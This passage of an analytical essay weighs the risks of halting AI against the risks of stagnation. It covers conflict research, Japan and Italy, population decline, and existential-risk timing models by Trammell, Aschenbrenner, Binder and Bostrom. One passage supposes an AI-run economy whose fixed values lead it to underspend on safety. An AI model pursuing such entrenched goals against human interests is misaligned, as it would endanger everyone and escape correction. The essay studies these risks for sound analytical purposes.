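### Sudden falls in income

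Many writers on this subject discuss stagnation and decline together. The economic historians Mark Koyama and Jared Rubin, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2022), write that the worst violence, intolerance and polarisation come in "stagnant or declining economies". A review published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth compares Friedman's modern society to a bicycle, which is stable only while its wheels spin. But slow growth, no growth and the loss of a tenth of output in a year are quite different, and nearly all the best research is about sudden losses.

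Much of the evidence concerns civil wars in poor countries. Simply comparing income and war proves little about whether low income causes war, because wars also destroy income. In 2004 Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti tried to isolate the effect of income by using rainfall, since African farmers depend heavily on rain and war does not change the weather. They studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, estimated how much changes in rainfall altered economic growth, and tested whether those changes in growth predicted conflicts that killed at least 25 people in a year. They found that a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points, in a region where countries were in conflict about 27 percent of the time.

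Antonio Ciccone challenged this result in 2011. The original study had measured the change in rainfall from one year to the next. A large drop can mean that the second year was dry or that the first was unusually wet. Ciccone found that the result came from the unusually wet first years, which makes little sense if drought causes war by ruining farmers. With newer data, he found no link between rainfall and conflict. Miguel and Satyanath replied that rainfall had less effect on African incomes after 2000, so data from later years could not test their theory. They may be right, but the finding would then depend on one region over two decades.

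The economists Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman studied how changes in world commodity prices affected war in developing countries from 1957 to 2007. When the price of coffee or copper falls, countries that export it become poorer for reasons that usually have nothing to do with their politics. They found that price shocks did not start new wars, even when the shocks were large and the countries were already at high risk. Higher prices did make existing wars shorter and less deadly. They suspected that journals had favoured studies that found an effect.

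A newer review, published in 2021 by Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin, helps explain the disagreement. It combined 46 natural experiments on commodity prices and armed conflict. The average effect was close to zero, but that average combined two opposite effects. Higher prices for crops that need many workers reduced conflict, while higher oil prices increased it. Higher coffee prices raise the incomes of many people who might otherwise join a militia, whereas oil money goes to whoever controls the wells, which makes them worth fighting over. Who receives the income seems to matter at least as much as the total amount.

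In rich countries, economic shocks have more often changed votes than started wars. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 percent on average, so a party with 10 percent would rise to 13. Protests and riots also became more common. The researchers did not find the same effects after ordinary recessions, and most of the political effects of a financial crisis faded within ten years.

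Greece shows how violent a rich democracy can become when its economy contracts. Its economy shrank by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013. Rioters fought the police in Athens. Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party whose members attacked immigrants and killed a left-wing musician, won about 7 percent of the vote in 2015 and became the third-largest party in parliament. Greece held free elections throughout, and in 2019 voters removed Golden Dawn from parliament. The next year a court convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation.

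A halt to AI would resemble these cases if it set off a financial crisis, but they would be poor guides if the halt only slowed later growth.

### Slow growth

Slow growth is harder to study because it has no clear starting date and much else changes over the same decades. The best historical evidence in Thiel's favour comes from a study of elections in the 1920s and 1930s by Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke. They found that support for the far right depended on how an economy had performed over several years, not only at the time of the vote. The effect was strongest where democracy was new and where governments let the depression drag on. But those economies had shrunk, often severely, before they stagnated.

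Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth found evidence for the fight over shares in European records from 1919 to 2008. Riots, demonstrations and political assassinations became more frequent when governments cut spending, and economic downturns did not explain most of this increase. A government whose revenue stops growing while its pension and health costs rise will eventually have to make such cuts, raise taxes or borrow.

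Share and land prices collapsed in Japan at the start of the 1990s. Growth in output per person fell from 3 to 4 percent a year in the 1980s to less than 1 percent over the next three decades, and average wages barely rose after inflation. Japan responded mostly by borrowing. It did not turn violent, which suggests that slow growth does not reliably make democracies violent.

Japan became safer. Police recorded about 1,240 murders and attempted murders in 1990 and about 870 in 2021. Total recorded crime rose to 2.85 million offences in 2002, then fell by about four-fifths. Japan did have shocking acts of violence, including a religious cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and the assassination of former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022, but neither arose from a conflict over how income was divided. Elections remained free. An anti-immigration party, Sanseito, made its first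 large gains only in 2025, after inflation had reduced real wages for several years.

Japan still suffered. After a banking crisis, suicides jumped from about 24,000 in 1997 to almost 33,000 in 1998, and they stayed above 30,000 a year until 2011. Many young people could find only temporary work, and fewer of them married. Thiel could call this the "deformed" society he predicted as the alternative to a violent one. That would save his prediction but weaken the case against halting AI, because people would not risk extinction to avoid living in a peaceful, ageing democracy with cheap healthcare.

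Japan is also an imperfect test. Much of its slow growth came from a shrinking workforce. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao calculated that output per working-age adult rose by about 32 percent between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than in the United States. Japan was already rich, it had few immigrants for politicians to blame, and it could buy drugs and software that other countries had invented. Its public debt also grew to more than twice its yearly output, and this borrowing may only have postponed part of the fight over how to divide income.

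Italy comes closer to having had no growth at all. Output per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000, and the country has more regional and political conflict than Japan. Yet homicides fell by more than half over the same period. But voters turned against the established parties, and in 2022 they elected a government led by a party with roots in the fascist movement. This fits Friedman's theory fairly well, but not Thiel's claim that parliamentary government stops working, since Italians still vote governments in and out.

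### Could institutions adapt?

Economists who favour "post-growth" policies think the trouble comes from institutions that assume growth, and that governments can redesign them. Tim Jackson made this case in *Prosperity Without Growth* (2009). Technology normally lets each worker produce more every year, so if output stays level, employers need fewer workers. Jackson would share out the remaining work through shorter hours and move more people into jobs such as nursing and teaching, where output per worker rises slowly. The economist Peter Victor built a computer model of Canada's economy in which growth gradually stopped. In the model, with a shorter working week and more spending on the poor, unemployment fell to about 4 percent and poverty roughly halved.

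Thiel answers that "we don't know how to make a zero-growth society work". He accepts that people should discuss how to live with low growth if it is unavoidable, but told UnHerd that the idea sounded like "a lazy excuse". In his First Things essay *Against Edenism*, he argues that representative democracy needs compromises in which both sides win, and that these become unlikely without technological progress.

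He has identified the weak point in Victor's model, which can show that a budget balances after a government moves money from the rich to the poor, but not that voters would agree to this. According to both Thiel and Friedman, voters would be least generous just when their own incomes had stopped rising. No modern democracy has deliberately stopped growing, so the post-growth economists have no full-scale success to cite. The experience of Japan and Italy suggests that societies can adapt to low growth, but slowly and often unhappily.

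The dispute matters less for AI than it first appears, because a halt would leave most other sources of growth in place. Someone can oppose a post-growth economy and still think a country could manage without superintelligence.

### Growth that few people share

Thiel's argument also depends on AI producing the kind of growth that keeps the peace. In Friedman's theory, growth does this only if it raises most people's incomes, and total output can rise without that happening. He noted in 2006 that the American economy had grown by 2.6 percent a year over the previous five years while the typical household's income had fallen behind inflation. If AI made its owners very rich and left most workers no better off, Friedman would expect the same intolerance as in a stagnant economy.

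Britain had something like this experience in the Industrial Revolution. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Textile workers smashed machines from 1811, and in 1830 farm labourers rioted across southern England. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to find where farmers had adopted threshing machines, which did work that had kept labourers employed through the winter. Places with the machines had more of the 1830 riots. To check that the machines were the cause, they used differences in soil, since threshing machines were more useful where heavy soils suited wheat. They reached the same conclusion. There was less rioting where workers could find other jobs nearby.

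The British state survived all of this, but wages rose only after two generations. AI might replace workers much faster than threshing machines did, and in many occupations at once. The research on commodity prices also gives reason for concern, because income from AI may go to the owners of a few companies and data centres, as oil money goes to the owners of wells. Thiel made a similar comparison in his 2022 interview with the Hoover Institution, likening California to Saudi Arabia because its technology companies produce enormous wealth that the state distributes badly.

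Thiel does not think people would put up with being discarded. He told Rogan that if the industry's best story was that humans would go the way of horses sent to the glue factory, he would probably want to become a Luddite too. In 2019 he accepted that runaway automation might call for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), and said growth of 3 or 4 percent a year would make such problems solvable.

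Growth on that scale would make redistribution easier to afford. A government could tax part of the new wealth and still leave AI's owners richer than before, the kind of bargain Thiel says growth makes possible. Whether it would do so depends on how much political power the owners had gained by then, and on whether workers who were no longer needed could still exert pressure by striking.

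## Would a world without advanced AI collapse, and could it recover?

Thiel fears that without growth, people would turn on one another. Scott Alexander went further in his 2023 post summarising the debate about pausing AI. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but the chance that people without AI would "end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century at more than 50 percent.

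Alexander thought the most likely killer was a pandemic engineered with synthetic biology. If humanity escaped that, he expected stagnation, authoritarian or mob rule, and falling birth rates to make the world poorer and its institutions worse. These problems would take a few generations to become a crisis, and he normally worried little about them because he expected new technology to arrive first.

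He thought that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer while adding little to the risk of decline, and he did not conclude that developers should speed up. He also doubted that a halt could last a century. An online forecasting tool projected that AI capable of transforming the world would arrive in 2040, and the date moved only to 2070 when he changed the settings to severely limit developers' computing power. A 50 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.7 percent a year, so a thirty-year delay would carry a risk of about 19 percent, or less if the danger builds up slowly.

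Alexander did not show how he reached 50 percent, and the blog posts he linked to give it little support. One reader pointed out that slower scientific progress is not a collapse, and that the cost of some services has risen during two centuries of growth. In his post on birth rates, Alexander had argued that some people exaggerate the danger. Other writers have made a better case for a high background risk.

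### Rome's silver and MacAskill's climber

The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies deal with problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, specialists and rules, which all take energy to support. The first additions bring large benefits and later ones bring smaller benefits, until a society uses nearly all its resources on upkeep and has no reserves for the next invasion or bad harvest. Rome paid for its early growth with the wealth of the places it conquered. Once the conquests stopped, emperors had to support the army from each year's harvest, and they put less and less silver in the coins.

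Tainter thought fossil fuels had helped modern societies avoid collapse, but that these societies would eventually need another new source of energy. He also thought no modern country could collapse alone, because its neighbours would support it or take it over, so the next collapse would be global.

AI is an awkward answer to Tainter's problem because it uses energy rather than supplying it. It might help by making research more productive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research does seem to have the falling returns that Tainter described. But solar power, a new source of energy, has been growing without help from advanced AI, and the price of panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s. Tainter gives good reasons to want cheap energy and better research, but not a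 reason to expect collapse within a century.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill considers a society that learns how to make deadly pathogens before it learns how to stop them. If progress ended there, the society would face the same risk every year until a catastrophe happened. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall by staying still. The comparison works well for background risk, but it assumes that the climber can reach the top. People who want to halt AI think that developing it is the most dangerous part of the climb.

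### Fewer people, fewer ideas

A halt to AI would leave humanity stuck in this way only if other kinds of progress stopped too. Falling birth rates are the best reason to think they might stop.

The United Nations (2024) expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). They think humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself. Governments have not found a reliable remedy. Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 children per woman to a record low of 0.87 in the decade to 2025, and its government has committed nearly $5.5 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year.

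In *The End of Economic Growth* (2022), the Stanford economist Charles Jones examined how a shrinking population could affect living standards. In most theories of growth, people become richer by discovering ideas that everyone can use, and a larger population discovers more of them. If the population shrinks at a steady rate, fewer people look for ideas each year, and the total number they ever find is limited. In what Jones calls the "Empty Planet" result, living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero.

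In his simplest model, income per person eventually reaches *e*^(*g*/*η*) times its present level, where *g* is the current growth rate and *η* is the rate at which the population shrinks. If both are 1 percent a year, people end up about 2.7 times as rich as today. If ideas also become harder to find, they end up only 60 to 90 percent richer.

The last people on Jones's Empty Planet are richer than people are now, so their living standards have not collapsed. Jones adds that living standards would fall if a shrinking society also lost knowledge. He says his results are not a forecast, and he names AI as one possible escape, because machines could find ideas in place of the missing people. He also warns against waiting too long to raise birth rates, because once productivity growth has slowed to about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy in his model no longer restores growth.

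Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that this sets a deadline for developing AI. His post *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* argues that the rate of innovation depends on the size of the economy, so innovation "grinds to a halt" as the economy shrinks. A reader objected that fewer people would innovate more slowly but would not stop. That is true in any given year, but if the economy keeps shrinking at a steady rate, the total amount of future innovation is limited.

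Hanson's *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*, on Overcoming Bias, estimates the innovation still to come. Suppose the economy doubles every *D* years until it peaks, then halves every *H* years. Its total output during the endless decline equals what another *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years of growth would have produced. With a doubling time of 24 years and a halving time of 60, this comes to about 43 years. If the peak is 30 years away, people can expect about as much innovation as 73 more years of growth would bring. Hanson concludes that anyone who wants human-level AI must get it with that much innovation, and that deliberately slowing AI makes this harder.

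A ten-year pause would use a modest part of Hanson's allowance, while a halt lasting most of the century could use nearly all of it. Even then, in Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he expects several centuries of economic decline rather than the end of civilisation. Growing religious communities with large families, such as the Amish, would then fill the world again.

Population decline is also too slow to explain much of Alexander's 50 percent. If the population peaked at 9 billion in 2056 and then fell by 1 percent a year, about 4.5 billion people would be alive in 2126. That is roughly as many as in 1980, although they would be much older on average and have more pensions to pay.

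### How faster growth could lower total risk

The economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner built a formal model of MacAskill's worry in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner argues that stagnation is the risky choice, because humanity would stay at a dangerous level of technology until a nuclear war or environmental disaster destroyed it.

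They suppose that the hazard rate, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, depends only on the level of technology. The hazard summed over all future years is *X*, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is *e*^(−*X*). If technology stops at a level with any danger at all, the hazard stays the same every year, *X* grows without limit, and a catastrophe is certain eventually. Going back to an earlier level would not help, because although the yearly danger may have been much lower in 1924, people returned to that level would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

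If technology keeps advancing, society passes through each stage of development once. Its risk at each stage is roughly the yearly chance of catastrophe multiplied by the number of years it spends there. If a stage carries a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe per year, a society that takes 40 years to get through it faces a risk of about 18 percent, and one that takes 20 years faces a risk of about 10 percent. Moving faster brings the dangerous stage sooner but lowers the total risk.

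This is useful only if a safer stage lies ahead, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth could produce one. In their fuller model, new technology makes the world more dangerous unless the government gives up some consumption for safety. At first people are fairly poor and value the extra consumption more than the safety. As they become richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and they have more to lose if everyone dies. The government then spends heavily on safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists use for pollution. The hazard falls fast enough to make long-term survival possible only if people value extra consumption much less as they get richer. Most economic estimates suggest that they do.

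In an illustrative simulation of the model, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is then about 65 percent. Jumping forward ten years in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology for ten years at today's hazard would lower it by about 0.6 points.

These effects are much smaller than Alexander's 20 percent figure for AI. If speeding up AI by ten years raised the chance that people lose control of it by even one percentage point, the added risk would outweigh the gain in the simulation. The numbers are only illustrative, and a higher background risk would make delay more dangerous.

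In the model, the hardship argument is stronger over very long periods. If Hanson is right and innovation stops for three centuries, a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would add up to about 26 percent, which is more than Alexander's figure for AI. That assumes people would do nothing in that time to make the world safer, although in Jones's model they would be richer than today and could afford to.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

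Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together, whereas a halt to AI would slow only part of it. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the speed of research as a whole. They also give an example in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast other technology advances. In that case, faster growth brings new dangers before the protections are ready and makes catastrophe certain where survival had been possible. Research on controlling AI could fit this example if it depends more on years of study than on having better models to experiment with.

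A halt could be part of the safety policy in their model, because banning a risky process is one way to give up consumption for safety. They say their result is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies. A wealthy society that banned superintelligence while continuing other research might be giving up consumption for safety, as they expect wealthy societies to do.

The result also changes if the danger comes from developing a technology (transition risk) instead of living with it (background risk). If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, going faster can increase the total. With transition risk alone, the safest course is to stop, because society then never runs the remaining experiments.

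Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* finds that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate may have an upper limit when faster experimentation raises transition risk, but stays above zero as long as there is any background risk.

Some people who use the model to argue for faster AI overlook this distinction. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 reduces exposure to danger. That would be right if the danger came from living with half-finished AI, but if it comes from taking a step before anyone has checked that it is safe, hurrying doesn't help and may do harm.

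Finally, the model assumes a single government that makes sensible choices for everyone. In a 2019 discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that rich countries still build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. More wealth does not remove that fear, so the hazard might never fall. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that competition and institutions affect how AI developers balance speed against safety. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an economy run by AI instead of by people. If the AI's values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was dangerous, it might not spend enough on safety, however rich the economy became.

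### Estimates by cause

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk from each cause separately in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI accounting for more than half. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, for the chance of human extinction by 2100. This question is narrower than Ord's because it leaves out collapses that humanity survives but never recovers from.

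| Cause | Ord | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The three sets of estimates of the danger differ greatly, but AI is the largest named cause in all of them. Ord's estimates for everything except AI add up to about 9 percent, including his allowance for unforeseen dangers. The institute also asked about disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The specialists put the chance of one by 2100 at 20 percent and the superforecasters at 9 percent, with disasters caused by AI included in both figures.

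Nobody has a track record of predicting the end of the world, and Ord warns that his numbers are rough. He has since said that the risk from nuclear war has probably risen and the risk from climate change has fallen. Still, Alexander's 50 percent looks very high compared with these estimates, unless most of it is the chance of decline without mass death.

### Dangers that AI makes worse

Subtracting AI from Ord's list leaves out any effect AI has on the other dangers, and it could raise or lower several of them. Engineered pandemics matter most here, because Alexander considered them the most likely way for a world without AI to end.

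In 2025 leading AI models began to outperform most expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), several developers added safeguards to their new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a team of top virologists on the virology test. With safeguards on the models and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to 0.4 percent.

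An epidemic of that size would fall far short of causing extinction, and answering test questions is easier than making a weapon. But if the experts are even roughly right, AI is causing part of the background risk it is supposed to protect people from. A halt would prevent more capable systems from adding to that risk, although people could still misuse the open models they already have.

Supporters of AI can reply that the same skills help scientists detect outbreaks and design vaccines, and that a superintelligence might end the danger altogether. But attackers may benefit from better AI some years before everyone else is protected, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defence has to reach billions of people.

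AI could also make authoritarian rule harder to escape. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some regimes fell when those people refused. A ruler with obedient AI systems would need far fewer of them. But AI is more clearly a remedy for stagnation and a shrinking workforce, so the case for needing it is stronger for the slow dangers on Alexander's list than for the sudden ones.

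### Could survivors rebuild?

If civilisation did collapse, the loss would be permanent only if the survivors died out or never recovered. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who studies global catastrophes, looked at whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She considered three cases:

- If half of humanity died and buildings and roads were undamaged, she thought extinction was exceedingly unlikely.
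- If 90 percent died in something like a nuclear war followed by years of cold, she thought it was very unlikely.
- If 99.99 percent died, leaving about 800,000 people in a damaged and colder world, she still thought it was fairly unlikely.

In the mildest case, she expects the food and other goods left behind by the dead to keep survivors alive for between one and ten years, while they learn to farm, fish and hunt. Learning this would be hard. Well-equipped European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers did not know how to find food there. But between one and two billion people today live by subsistence farming, and many of them already have the skills.

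The survivors would also be scattered. Rodriguez imagines eight million people living in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99 percent chance of being wiped out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45 percent. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a long winter or a new disease could strike many groups at once. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000.

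Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and it doesn't consider whether a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation could follow the first catastrophe. Few people have studied the subject, and she may have spent more time on it than anyone else, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*.

The American geochemist Harrison Brown suggested in *The Challenge of Man's Future* (1954) that survivors of a collapse might live on for thousands of years without rebuilding industry. The first industrial societies used coal and rich ores near the surface, and their descendants have dug up much of both. A society that had to start again would find only deposits that take advanced machinery to reach. Fred Hoyle, who later argued that the choice was nuclear energy or extinction, made the same point in 1964, when he called the climb to high technology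 "a one-shot affair".

Metals would be less of an obstacle to recovery. Mined metals remain in buildings, cars and cables, where survivors could find them in a purer form than in ore. The supply of phosphorus for fertiliser may not be an obstacle either. *A quick review of resource depletion* cites an estimate by the researcher John Halstead that reserves would last at least 6,000 years.

Energy is harder to replace because coal can be burned only once. But a great deal of coal remains, some of it close to the surface, and MacAskill has argued for leaving it there partly so that survivors could use it. Survivors could also use rivers to power mills and generators, and make iron with charcoal from planted trees, as Brazil already does for some of its iron. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about how to restart civilisation, has suggested that a society could industrialise without fossil fuels,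 though probably more slowly. Survivors would also have a big advantage over people in 1750, because they would know that engines, vaccines and electricity were possible and would have books explaining how they worked.

Hoyle was therefore probably too pessimistic, but nobody can be sure, because no society has industrialised twice. A society that did recover would eventually have to decide again whether to build superintelligence. It might choose more wisely after a disaster, or it might be poorer, more warlike and less careful.

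### Why 20 percent and 50 percent are not comparable

Alexander's 20 percent is his estimate of the chance that AI destroys the world, which would be permanent. His 50 percent includes extinction, but also a decline like Venezuela's. Venezuela's economy shrank by roughly three-quarters between 2013 and 2021, and more than seven million people left, but most Venezuelans survived and the country could still recover.

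Suppose that 5 of Alexander's 50 points stand for extinction and the other 45 for severe decline, and that one decline in ten is permanent. The chance of a permanent loss without AI is then 9.5 percent, less than half his figure for AI. But he named engineered pandemics as the likeliest outcome, so he may have had a different split in mind. If 30 points stood for extinction and 20 for severe decline, the chance of a permanent loss would be 32 percent, and a world without AI would be more dangerous. Rodriguez's analysis supports a split closer to the first, because even a pandemic that killed nearly everyone would probably leave enough people for humanity to survive.

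The difference between collapse and extinction matters less on a person-affecting view, which focuses on people alive today. A collapse that killed 99 percent of them would be almost as bad for them as extinction, even if their distant descendants might rebuild. But many people alive today would die of old age before a decline lasting several generations reached its worst.

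## Weighing AI risk against the risk of waiting

Alexander's 20 percent and 50 percent also leave out time. If researchers are learning how to control AI, building superintelligence will be less dangerous in ten years than it is today, but humanity first has to survive those ten years. A short formula can compare the safety gained by waiting with the risk of not surviving the wait.

### A simple timing model

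Suppose humanity builds superintelligence *T* years from now. Until then it faces a background risk of *h* a year. Building superintelligence carries a transition risk, which would be *p*₀ today and shrinks at a rate of *r* a year as safety research advances. If the transition goes well, humanity is safe from then on. Its chance of survival is:

*e*^(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*₀ × *e*^(−*rT*))

The first part is the chance of reaching year *T* without a catastrophe. The second part is the chance that the transition then succeeds.

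To find the best *T*, suppose that the transition risk has fallen to *p* and humanity is considering waiting another year. The extra year would lower the transition risk by about *r* × *p*. It would also bring a chance *h* of some other catastrophe, which matters only if the transition would have succeeded, so the expected loss is about *h* × (1 − *p*). The gain is larger than the loss as long as *p* is above *h*/(*h* + *r*), so humanity should wait until the transition risk falls to that level and then build. The wait lasts ln(*p*₀ × (*h* + *r*)/*h*)/*r* years, or zero if the risk is already low enough.

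Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) gives a more general version of this model. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to build is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. Binder's rule works even if both rates change over time, and it gives the cutoff *h*/(*h* + *r*) when they are constant. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and AI risk falling by 10 percent a year, the cutoff is about 1 percent. Binder also pointed out that if the background risk never drops below some minimum, even a very bad gamble on superintelligence is better than never building it.

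Alexander's figures illustrate the calculation. His 20 percent is the starting AI risk, and his 50 percent, spread evenly over a century, gives a background risk of 0.69 percent a year. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces AI risk, so this example assumes 5 percent a year. AI risk then falls to the cutoff, about 12 percent, in about 10 years. Humanity should wait until then, which raises its chance of survival from 80 percent to 82 percent.

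If the background risk is ten times smaller, the best wait becomes about 54 years, and the chance of survival rises to about 95 percent. The result is the same if Alexander's 50 percent figure is right but only one collapse in ten is permanent, provided permanent loss is all that matters.

| Starting AI risk | Background risk per year | Safety progress per year | Best wait | Survival if built now | Survival after the best wait |
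|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69% | 5% | 10 years | 80% | 82% |
| 20% | 0.069% | 5% | 54 years | 80% | 95% |
| 20% | 0.69% | 1% | None | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.69% | 10% | 11 years | 80% | 86% |
| 5% | 0.69% | 5% | None | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 0.69% | 5% | 41 years | 5% | 66% |

People who disagree about halting AI may therefore be using the same reasoning with different numbers. If the starting risk is 5 percent, the higher background risk makes any delay a mistake, but if it is 95 percent, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a delay of four decades is easily worth it.

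At the model's higher background risk, any delay of more than about 22 years is worse than building at once, and a century's halt would cut the chance of survival to 50 percent. At the lower risk, a century's halt would still leave a 93 percent chance, close to the best possible. Someone who thought the two levels of risk equally likely would do best to plan a delay of about 22 years and revise the plan as the evidence improved.

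### Where the model could go wrong

The least certain number is *r*. With Alexander's figures, waiting is worthwhile only if safety research reduces the risk by more than about 2.8 percent a year. Research might easily exceed that rate while developers are building new systems to study, but it might progress more slowly under a strict halt. Bostrom also warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, and AI would then advance explosively once the pause ended. The risk might therefore be higher after the pause than before it.

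Governments can influence *r* by paying for more research. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, the economist behind the Empty Planet result, uses what Americans pay to avoid ordinary dangers to estimate that a person would give up about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. If AI posed a risk of that size over the next two decades, spending 5 percent of national output on safety every year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduced the risk. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent is worthwhile even if he gives no weight to future generations. In the timing model, doubling safety progress to 10 percent a year raises the chance of survival from 82 to 86 percent and adds only about a year to the best wait.

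The 54-year wait is also too long for anyone who cares about recoverable collapses. Counting only permanent losses gives no weight to a collapse that kills billions of people, so long as their descendants rebuild. Such a collapse would also destroy laboratories and scatter researchers, and the survivors might have to restart work on AI safety.

Finally, the model has one decision-maker acting for humanity. Binder noted that a government or company cares more about its own survival, which is less secure than that of the species. In this model, a country that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would accept an AI risk of about 17 percent if safety improved by 5 percent a year. If safety researchers lowered the risk from 25 percent to 15 percent and shared their methods, the country might therefore build at once, although it would be better for humanity to wait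 until the risk was lower still.

### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the lifespans of people now alive, comparing humanity to a heart patient considering surgery. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's annual chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average.

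If *x* is the chance that building superintelligence immediately kills everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. That is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The general condition is:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *q*₀ are the yearly death rate and quality of life before superintelligence, and *m*₁ and *q*₁ are the same quantities after it. The 97 percent figure depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence only raised people's remaining years from 40 to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent.

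These thresholds compare building superintelligence now with never building it. If people can instead wait for safer methods, Bostrom's cutoff becomes (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). This resembles the formula for humanity's survival, with ordinary death replacing background risk. He assumes a death rate of 2.5 percent a year before superintelligence. If safety improves by 5 percent a year, the cutoff is about 32 percent, so by this formula people facing a 20 percent AI risk should build at once.

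Bostrom finds that it is better to build early if safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little while people go on dying. Long delays make sense when progress is moderate and the starting risk is high. With a starting risk of 95 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, even his formula gives a wait of about 21 years.

The 2.5 percent is almost entirely death from ageing and illness. Bostrom mentions the dangers of war and pandemic, but his calculation would give the same answer in a peaceful, prosperous world without them. Even when he doubles the death rate in the period just before superintelligence is launched, the best pause becomes only modestly shorter. His argument therefore concerns the benefits that a halt would forgo, and it doesn't support the claim that civilisation would collapse without AI.

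Bostrom's death rate also makes short delays look worse than they are. He gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's population. At that rate, the cutoff falls from 32 percent to about 12 percent. It would rise again as people now alive grow older and their death rate increases. But with a starting risk of 20 percent, they would still do best to wait several years, whereas Bostrom's rate favors building at once. This result gives no weight to future generations.

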